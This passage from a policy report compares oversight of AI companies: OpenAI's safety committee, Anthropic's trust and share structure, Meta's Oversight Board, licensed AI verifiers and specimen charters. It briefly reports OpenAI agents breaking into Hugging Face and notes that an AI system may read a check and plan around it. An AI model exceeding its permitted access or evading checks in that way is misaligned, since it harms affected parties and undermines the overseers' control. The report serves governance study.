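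The lawsuit also holds the company to account more directly than it does the committee. The claims that Xinhua describes rest on unfair competition and public nuisance, not on the 2025 agreement, so the court may never have to decide whether the committee had proper access or resources. The case might still reveal a good deal about the committee's work, since the best public evidence of it came from Kolter's testimony in another lawsuit. But the Foundation is now a defendant, and a memo in which the committee criticised the company could become evidence against the Foundation. This gives the committee's members a reason to put less in writing when outsiders most need a record.

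The two states could ask for that record without waiting for a trial. They could meet the committee and request a list of every model it has reviewed, with the date, the decision and whether managers had wanted a different one. Most of that list could be public, because it would reveal little about how the models work. Not For Private Gain wanted OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026, to describe when and how the committee had delayed releases. It also asked the company to publish the resolution that defines the committee's powers and the contract that gives it a right of approval.

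## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Meta's Oversight Board

California and Delaware can question OpenAI's committee because a nonprofit controls the company. Anthropic and Meta have no nonprofit parent, but each has set up an overseer partly outside the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors. Meta's Oversight Board has no say over directors, but it can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts on its social networks.

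### One share and four directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But shareholders normally elect directors, and shareholders may care mainly about profit. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to strike this balance properly when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. It therefore gave people with no financial stake in the company the power to elect most of its directors.

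The details of the trust's powers became much clearer on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The stock pays nothing and carries no vote on other shareholder business. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, kept these terms. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Class T consists of a single share with no expiry date.

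The board has seven seats, and the trust fills four. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. That left the trust with three of the six sitting directors, and under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board but went without one for several months because it had not used its main power, appointing directors.

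*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over the company's daily management or strategy. They advise managers, and they must receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Loops presumes that the notice is meant to let the trust act through its directors to stop something it dislikes. This would be slow if the directors disagreed, because the trust would first have to replace them.

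### What the founders' share changes

Before the offering, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, and holders of preferred shares, mostly investors, elected one. Anthropic's seven co-founders now share control of a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of those three directors. Buyers of the public shares split the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares the company issues. Anthropic warned them in the filing that they generally could not affect any vote "regardless of how they vote".

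If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the split among public shareholders. This share ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three sections with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms make it harder for a buyer to take over the board in one election.

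The founders' share helps the trust by protecting the company from impatient investors, but it also leaves the trust facing a permanent bloc of three directors it did not choose. A check on one of the trust's own four directors, whom the company calls "designated", matters more in a conflict. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays a TechCrunch report, if the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve and send the question to a vote of employees. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some issues.

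If the trustees wanted the board to halt a profitable model and the directors refused, the trustees could replace three directors on their own authority. But if the committee objected to the removal of the fourth and the employees agreed, that director would stay and could join the founders' three directors to outvote the trust four to three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

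Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq, where the shares are listed, normally expects such committees to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. The trust's power therefore allowed a manager to join the committee that can contest the trust's choice.

An employee vote could go either way, because many employees joined Anthropic for its concern with safety and many own shares that would lose value if a model were halted. The formal vote under Anthropic's rule is more orderly than the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI, but it means that a trust created to resist financial pressure may have to persuade people who are under that pressure themselves.

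### Whom the trustees answer to

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. One of the five seats was then vacant.

A one-year term gives a trustee little protection against the other trustees, far less than the seven years or more that the Venice Commission recommends for ombudsmen. A trustee who wanted to confront the company when the others preferred to avoid conflict might lose the seat within months, without anyone having to allege a fault.

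Outsiders have some power over the trust as a whole. Legally it is a purpose trust, which means it exists to pursue a goal and has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting them. Somebody else must be able to enforce it. A 2023 account by the law professor John Morley and the lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), sets out who can change it:

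- The trustees and the stockholders can amend it together.
- The trustees and the directors could amend it together until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders can amend it without the trustees' consent. The required share of votes rises over time.

Morley and his co-authors call the last route a "failsafe" for stockholders. They also write that the company, and stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can enforce the trust agreement.

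*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not disclosed the size of the supermajority, so readers could not tell how easily stockholders could overrule the trust. The founders' new share makes this more important. If it counts towards a supermajority, no group of investors could reach one without the founders, and the founders would need far fewer allies. At a hypothetical threshold of 75 per cent, they would need only half of the public votes.

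These provisions give the trustees an account-holder in Bovens's sense, but a badly chosen one. The trustees can be sued, or have their powers rewritten, by the company and its investors, whose interests they may have to oppose. The public, for whose benefit the trust exists, can do neither. Delaware law likewise allows only shareholders to sue directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its goals. In a listed company, those shareholders must hold at least 2 per cent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. State attorneys general probably have a weaker legal position here than at OpenAI, where they negotiated as supervisors of a nonprofit.

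The public knew little about any of this until the offering. In October loops wrote that the trust agreement was private, as was a voting agreement that might restrict how the trust chooses directors, and urged Anthropic to publish both. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, made the same complaint about undisclosed terms two weeks later. The filing then explained the share classes and the limits of the trust's authority. These rules don't show how the trustees have acted. The public record of the trust consists almost entirely of appointments, and does not show which warnings the trustees received, what advice they gave or whether managers followed it.

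### For and against trustees who choose themselves

The argument for self-appointment is that investors cannot replace a trustee who gets in their way. Anthropic's investors include companies it depends on. Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of stock in November, and Google bought about $10 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If these companies elected the trustees, they could choose people who would never delay a model that needed their equipment.

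In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave an example of the pressure on directors to put shareholders first. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for the platform, their duties to shareholders required them to accept his offer because it was so far above the company's value. A public benefit charter lets directors refuse such an offer, and a trust that elects the directors adds people who might want them to refuse.

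The argument against this arrangement is that nobody else can replace a bad trustee either. Investors can weaken or rewrite the trust if they have enough votes, but no outside body can remove one lazy or conflicted trustee and keep the rest. The trustees' long delay in filling a seat on Anthropic's board shows the problem on a small scale. Britain's Treasury was also slow to fill a seat at its budget watchdog, but MPs could summon ministers to explain the delay. Nobody has a comparable right to question the trustees.

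Self-appointment also does not stop a trustee from joining the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But Anthropic's description of its trustees as "financially disinterested" is true of their present income, not of a salary the company might offer them later. A rule barring trustees from working there for two years after they leave would do the trust little harm, since people like Bernanke do not need the job.

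The trust may also lack the expertise to notice a safety problem. Anthropic wrote in the filing that the trustees should have expertise in AI safety among other fields. The four in office in October were known for global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee are trust appointees whose main careers were in pharmaceuticals and corporate finance. Specialists such as METR could advise the trustees, but the trustees would still need to know when to ask.

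Most of the scholars' doubts concern what will happen when the mission becomes expensive. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, expects the real test when public benefit and profit conflict. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, asked Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a commitment to safety last. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who would get to say no. Under the published rules, the trust can say no only if its directors agree with it or if it can replace enough of them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote that Anthropic regards the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

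### How Meta's board works

Meta, then called Facebook, published a charter for its Oversight Board in 2019, after years of criticism that one company, and largely one man, decided what billions of people could post. The board began taking cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to it once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases.

To separate the Oversight Board's funding from the company, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust and in 2022 promised another $150 million. The trustees, whom Meta initially appointed, pay the board's staff and members. In April 2025 a board spokesperson told Reuters that Meta would provide at least $35 million a year through 2027. This commitment protects the board from a sudden cut during that period, but Meta will decide on later funding while members are still ruling on its conduct.

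Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then picked the other early members jointly with the company. The board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members may serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. This rule clearly separates conduct from findings, and on paper it gives members better protection than Anthropic's trustees have.

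Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy advice is not binding, and Meta has promised only to reply to it in public, normally within 60 days.

A 2023 case about Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, shows the difference between the board's binding rulings and its recommendations. Hun Sen had threatened political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta left up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, but Meta declined.

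### The figures, and a change made without the board

Users sent the Oversight Board nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023, and it decided about 50 cases. It picks cases that raise wider questions, so its influence depends mostly on the recommendations it attaches to its decisions. In a December 2025 review of its first five years, the board reported that Meta had acted on 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations. This figure is open to the same doubts as ombudsmen's acceptance rates.

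In December 2022 the Oversight Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and business partners extra review before Meta removed them. Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, said it would study one, and declined five. Its acceptance rate was 81 per cent if partial acceptances are included, but 34 per cent if only full acceptances are counted.

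The board had learned partly from the press how important cross-check was. Meta had mentioned the programme during the earlier case about Donald Trump's suspension, without explaining its scale. After the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents in 2021, the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming. The board controls its own reports, so it was able to make this complaint publicly, but it could not have discovered the omission by itself.

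In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board had ruled or advised on both subjects, but Meta did not seek a formal opinion from it first, and the charter did not require Meta to do so. Meta must obey the board's decisions about posts, but it writes the rules that the board applies.

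The board responded in April with decisions on 11 cases. It criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without first publishing an assessment of their effect on human rights. It ordered the removal of some posts supporting the previous summer's anti-immigrant riots in Britain, and allowed two videos about transgender people to stay up, though critics had wanted Meta to remove them. The new policy remained in place. Meta could fairly reply that its owners and managers should set company policy, rather than a panel they had appointed, but by that argument it would not need to consult the board on anything important.

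Meta had already replaced fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system of comments by users, when it asked the board for advice in late 2025. The request covered the narrower question of which countries should not get Community Notes.

The Oversight Board's remit has widened. At first it could review only posts that Meta had taken down. It can now also review posts left up, it has covered Meta's newer network, Threads, since 2024, and in January 2026 it took its first case about the permanent loss of an account. It can rule on AI-generated images that people post, but its charter gives it no role in deciding whether Meta may release an AI model.

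### Power without a record, and a record without power

Anthropic's trust could, in principle, stop a dangerous release by changing who decides on it, while Meta's board could not stop Meta from changing even the rules the board interprets. Yet outsiders can judge the Oversight Board's work much better than the trust's. The board publishes its reasons, so lawyers have criticised particular rulings, and anyone can compare a recommendation with Meta's reply and with what the company did next. When Meta ignored the board in 2025, the public knew within hours and could later read the board's written objections.

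Outsiders could follow a similar dispute at Anthropic only if the trust or the company revealed it. The trustees may have changed several important decisions through private advice, or they may have approved whatever managers brought them. The appointments are consistent with both accounts. Confidentiality is partly justified because managers may speak more freely to trustees who will not quote them. That reason does not apply to a yearly statement of how many times the trustees received advance notice, how often they objected and whether the company then changed course. The statement could omit what each dispute was about.

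The Oversight Board explains its conduct to the public, but this openness has not made it fully accountable, because the public cannot impose consequences on it. Only Meta has obvious leverage, through the Board's funding after 2027. The Board's members do at least know which decisions they will have to defend, and their critics know where to find those decisions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trust, which has been able to elect directors for a shorter time and has never faced a public test like the one in January 2025. A body that chooses directors also has less to publish than one that settles disputes. Still, Anthropic asks the public in its prospectus to trust that the arrangement will work when safety becomes costly. Meta's record is a reason to be careful with that assumption, because the company obeyed its board on hundreds of single posts and then changed the policy behind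 them without asking the board.

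## Proposed designs for AI oversight bodies, compared with the record

Anthropic and Meta wrote the rules for their own overseers. During 2026, legislators and researchers proposed designs in which outsiders would write those rules, and the history of older oversight bodies gives some idea of which parts would work.

### Licensed private verifiers

The design with the most political support is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private group of experts that a government licenses to check AI systems. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, wants the government to set safety goals and leave the technical tests to competing IVOs, so that the tests keep pace with AI.

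Connecticut will try this in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, according to BABL AI. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Letting companies use the results as evidence is one way this could happen, because a lenient verifier would in effect be selling protection from lawsuits.

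California's law, signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier and on what grounds it may suspend or drop one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Illinois does not use licences, but from 2028 it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report within 30 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

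A bipartisan bill in Congress would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license verifiers and would require the largest developers to hire one (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain in writing what it would fix, and the verifier would have seven more to judge whether that was enough. The bill would also override state audit laws such as the one in Illinois (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The House referred it to committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

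The company picks and pays its own verifier in California, in Illinois and under the federal bill. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this to credit ratings before 2008, when a bank that could not get a top rating from one agency would go to another. California bans payment that depends on the result, but verifiers will still want repeat business.

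Kalkar and colleagues propose that a fund administrator, rather than the company, assign a verifier to each job. The administrator would collect compulsory fees and pay the verifier for completing agreed stages. A company could object to a verifier with a documented conflict of interest, but could not choose the replacement. Verifiers could not sell advice to the companies they check. If a company withheld information, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence instead of passing the company.

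| | California | FRONTIER Act | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | State agency | Under Secretary of Commerce | A separate body, possibly outside government |
| Who chooses the verifier | The company | The company | Fund administrator |
| Who pays | The company | The company | All companies, through the fund |
| Who can withdraw a licence | The same agency | The Under Secretary | The licensing body, after reviewing the verifier's work |

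Kalkar and her co-authors work for groups that evaluate AI, so they could gain from such a fund. But the experience of the centrally paid pollution auditors in Gujarat supports the idea, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar. The fund would have to cover computing as well as fees. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI.

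One model for the fund is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors and is funded by compulsory fees from listed companies. Its history suggests that steady funding does not protect a body's leaders from removal. The Supreme Court struck down the board members' strong protection from removal in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, then forced out one chair in 2021 and another in 2025, each time after a new President took office. The leaders of an American licensing body for AI verifiers would probably be just as vulnerable.

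The federal bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence after certain findings, including that the verifier's methods have become obsolete. This would allow the removal of mediocre verifiers, whom ordinary for-cause rules tend to protect. But whether methods are obsolete is partly a matter of opinion, so an Under Secretary could use this ground to punish a verifier who had embarrassed a favoured company. Expert panels would advise on revocations, and this would be a better safeguard if they had to publish their advice.

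A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. A cautious verifier could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones hard to pick out. The bill would shield licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for carelessness.

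### A body that judges companies' answers

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a much smaller body that could only publish. Companies would answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

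An answer would count only if it named a person and gave a date, a number that others could measure, and a stop that somebody had used or tested. A company could also admit that nobody had used or tested one.

The term sheet proposes a body of five to seven members from fields such as AI safety, public health, investment and law, with no seat for any company or fund the body judges. Members would serve three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. AI companies and large investors would pay a levy into a pool that paid the members. The body would need two years of funding before it published its first judgement. It would print each organisation's response, unchanged, beside its own verdict, and publish a yearly account of its mistakes. If nobody took part within two years, it would dissolve.

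Removal by fellow members keeps companies and ministers out of the decision, but it gives little protection to a member who annoys the others. Anthropic's trustees are in a similar position. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not specify who appoints the members, which probably matters more than who removes them. The funding rule also limits each contributor to 20 per cent. If five contributors paid equal shares and one left, the other four would each be paying 25 per cent, which is over the limit.

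The body's narrow task is its best feature. Anyone can see whether an answer contains a name and a number, so readers could check its verdicts, which they can't do with most of METR's findings on Anthropic. But a company could pass without being safe. OpenAI could probably answer the first question well by naming Zico Kolter, giving the date of the 2024 resolution and counting the two delays his committee had formally requested. It could have given the same answer in June 2026, weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic would have more trouble, since nobody outside the company knows how often its trustees have objected to anything.

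A company could also ignore the questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors and customers would then ask why, and they present publication as a first step towards contracts and laws. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

### Internal auditors and outside audits

A board cannot learn from published answers what is happening inside its company this week. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence need an internal audit team that checks how well the company manages risk and reports to the board instead of to managers. With Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, he also set out the choices a company faces in designing an ethics board, such as its legal form, members and resources, and whether its decisions are binding. OpenAI's committee can make binding decisions but has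 limited resources. Internal auditors who reported to it would give it staff.

Inspectors general are the closest public equivalent to internal auditors, and their dismissals suggest that reporting to a committee is not enough to protect an auditor's independence. The committee, not the chief executive, would also need the power to hire and dismiss the head of internal audit.

Outside audits vary so much in depth that readers learn little from the word "audited". In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher whose institute promotes such audits, and his colleagues proposed a scale of assurance levels. It runs from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fall well short of the highest level, since the company could drop a check and remove evidence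 from the report. Publishing the level would let readers see this at once, though companies might advertise a low level as a pass.

### Specimen charter for a government institute

This charter is an illustration, written for a parliamentary system like Britain's.

> The minister nominates a director after an open competition and within 60 days of a vacancy. A parliamentary committee must consent. If the minister misses the deadline, the committee chooses the director. The director serves one six-year term.

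The Treasury Committee's veto over the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) supports the consent rule, and the slow search for Richard Hughes's successor supports the deadline. Hungary's first fiscal council is evidence against relying on a long term, since its nine-year terms did not protect it.

> 2. Removal. The minister may dismiss the director only for incapacity, misconduct or serious neglect. Before any dismissal, an investigator chosen by the committee must publish the facts within 90 days, and the committee must then consent to the dismissal.

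President Trump's dismissals of inspectors general suggest that a duty to give notice and reasons is not enough protection. The 90-day limit responds to delays by the inspectors general's Integrity Committee. The OBR's similar consent rule is still untested. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* would probably rule out this clause for an institute with power over companies.

> 3. Parliament approves the institute's budget as a separate item, for three years at a time, and the government must release the money on fixed dates.

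The fixed dates might have prevented the 2025 shutdown of the inspectors general's council, but no clause can stop a determined majority from cutting the next funding settlement, as Hungary's majority did.

> 4. Access. A company that sells an advanced model in the country must give the institute the access the director reasonably requests, under secure conditions. The director reports any refusal to a separate regulator, which can impose a fine.

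The OBR's legal right to government information is a precedent for giving AISI a legal right of access. The interruption of AISI's access at the White House's request shows that an institute without such a right can be cut off. But the episode also suggests that a legal right might not be enough, because a company under pressure from Washington might pay a fine for refusing access or stop selling in Britain.

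> 5. **Publication and reply.** The institute publishes each finding within 60 days, in its own name, and lists anything it withholds for security reasons. It may publish urgent warnings immediately. The minister and the company must each reply publicly within 60 days and give reasons.

Under this clause, publishing a warning like AISI's November letter would no longer require the Prime Minister's consent. The British state pension case supports the duty to give reasons, though it also shows that giving them may not change the decision.

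> 6. **Outside review.** Every two years, scientists appointed by the committee repeat a random sample of the institute's tests, examine what it chose not to test, and publish their conclusions. They cannot change the institute's findings.

The surprise repeat readings in Gujarat support using a random sample. Reviewing what the institute chose not to test would cover something that peer reviews of inspectors general leave out. But a single mismatch between test results would prove little, because AI tests are hard to repeat exactly.

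### Specimen charter for a company safety board

This charter is also an illustration. A company could adopt it on its own but could later repeal it, so it would work better as part of a contract with an outsider who could sue to enforce it.

> 1. **Appointment.** Two outside scientific bodies name four of the seven members, and those four choose the other three. No member may work for the company, own its shares or do business with it, or take a job there within two years of leaving.

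OpenAI's overlapping boards and the Anthropic trustee who left for a job at the company both support the proposed restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have not let outsiders name most of their overseers, so the proposal to do so has no close precedent at these companies.

> 2. Removal. Members serve a single four-year term. Only an outside arbitrator may remove a member, and only for breaking a published code of conduct, never for a decision they made.

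Meta's Oversight Board has a similar rule, which its trustees apply. The single term avoids the weakness of Anthropic's one-year renewable terms. But no rule on removal would have stopped Meta from changing the policy its board was applying.

> 3. Budget. The company keeps at least two years of the board's costs in a trust and tops it up every January.

One proposed clause would require a company to keep at least two years of its oversight board's costs in a trust. It is modeled on Meta's trust for its Oversight Board, though that trust depends on Meta's willingness to keep adding money. Under the clause, a board costing $35 million a year would always have at least $70 million, so it could keep working for two years after the company stopped paying.

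> 4. **Access.** The board has its own staff, including the company's internal auditors. It may read any record and speak to any employee in private. Managers must tell it about a serious incident within 72 hours.

It is unclear what OpenAI's committee knew before the July break-in, which supports the duty to tell the board. Illinois will give developers the same 72 hours to report incidents to the state. People may reveal little in private conversations after dismissals like those at OpenAI.

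> **5. Publication and reply.** The board publishes a dated list of every model it reviews, with its decision and whether managers disagreed. If the board objects to a release, the company waits until its directors have voted to go ahead and published their names and reasons.

Meta's Oversight Board is the precedent for publishing decisions. However, directors may readily override an oversight body in public, as Meta did when it rejected the board's advice on Hun Sen.

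> 6. **Outside review.** Every two years, an auditor the company does not choose examines how the board works and publishes a report. State attorneys general may read the full records.

California's investigation of OpenAI supports the last sentence, because the state says it learned of incidents the company had not disclosed. The drawback is that members may put less in writing.

### Whether the designs are too slow

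Almost every clause in both charters comes from an organisation that changes slowly, while AI companies change quickly. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading laboratory releases a model about every two months on average. At that pace a review every two years would cover a dozen releases, and a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could report only once every three. The British ombudsman spent about six years on the pension complaints. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede much of this objection, writing that older mechanisms dealt with slower risks, mostly within one country, and that an AI system may be able to read a check and plan around it.

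Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, for each new model, a company publish how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose scope the team had fixed beforehand. The company would also commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before the next step. If building time fell from six months to two while a review still took three, the published figures would show that the company was releasing new models before anyone had finished checking the previous ones. They stress that the figures are only a warning sign, since a longer review is not necessarily a better one.

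Other defenders of these designs rely on shorter deadlines. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier seven days to report that an earlier assurance no longer held, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophe to the Commerce Secretary. Older bodies have also worked quickly when they already had staff and data, as Hungary's first council did with its budget amendments. Secure terms and funding can take years to establish, but this need not slow a given test if they are in place before the dispute starts.

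Verifiers could work faster by using AI themselves, as METR did, but they would then depend on tools from the companies they check. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, also argues that oversight under the federal bill would begin too late unless companies keep records at the time. A reviewer can still judge a decision fairly a year later if the people who made it wrote down the evidence and the objections beforehand.

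These measures make checking faster, but a company could still release its next model before the check was complete. A rule requiring companies to wait would seriously disadvantage the first one to adopt it, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the rule take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed a contract. Until then, a company that broke its own published rule would only have to explain itself.
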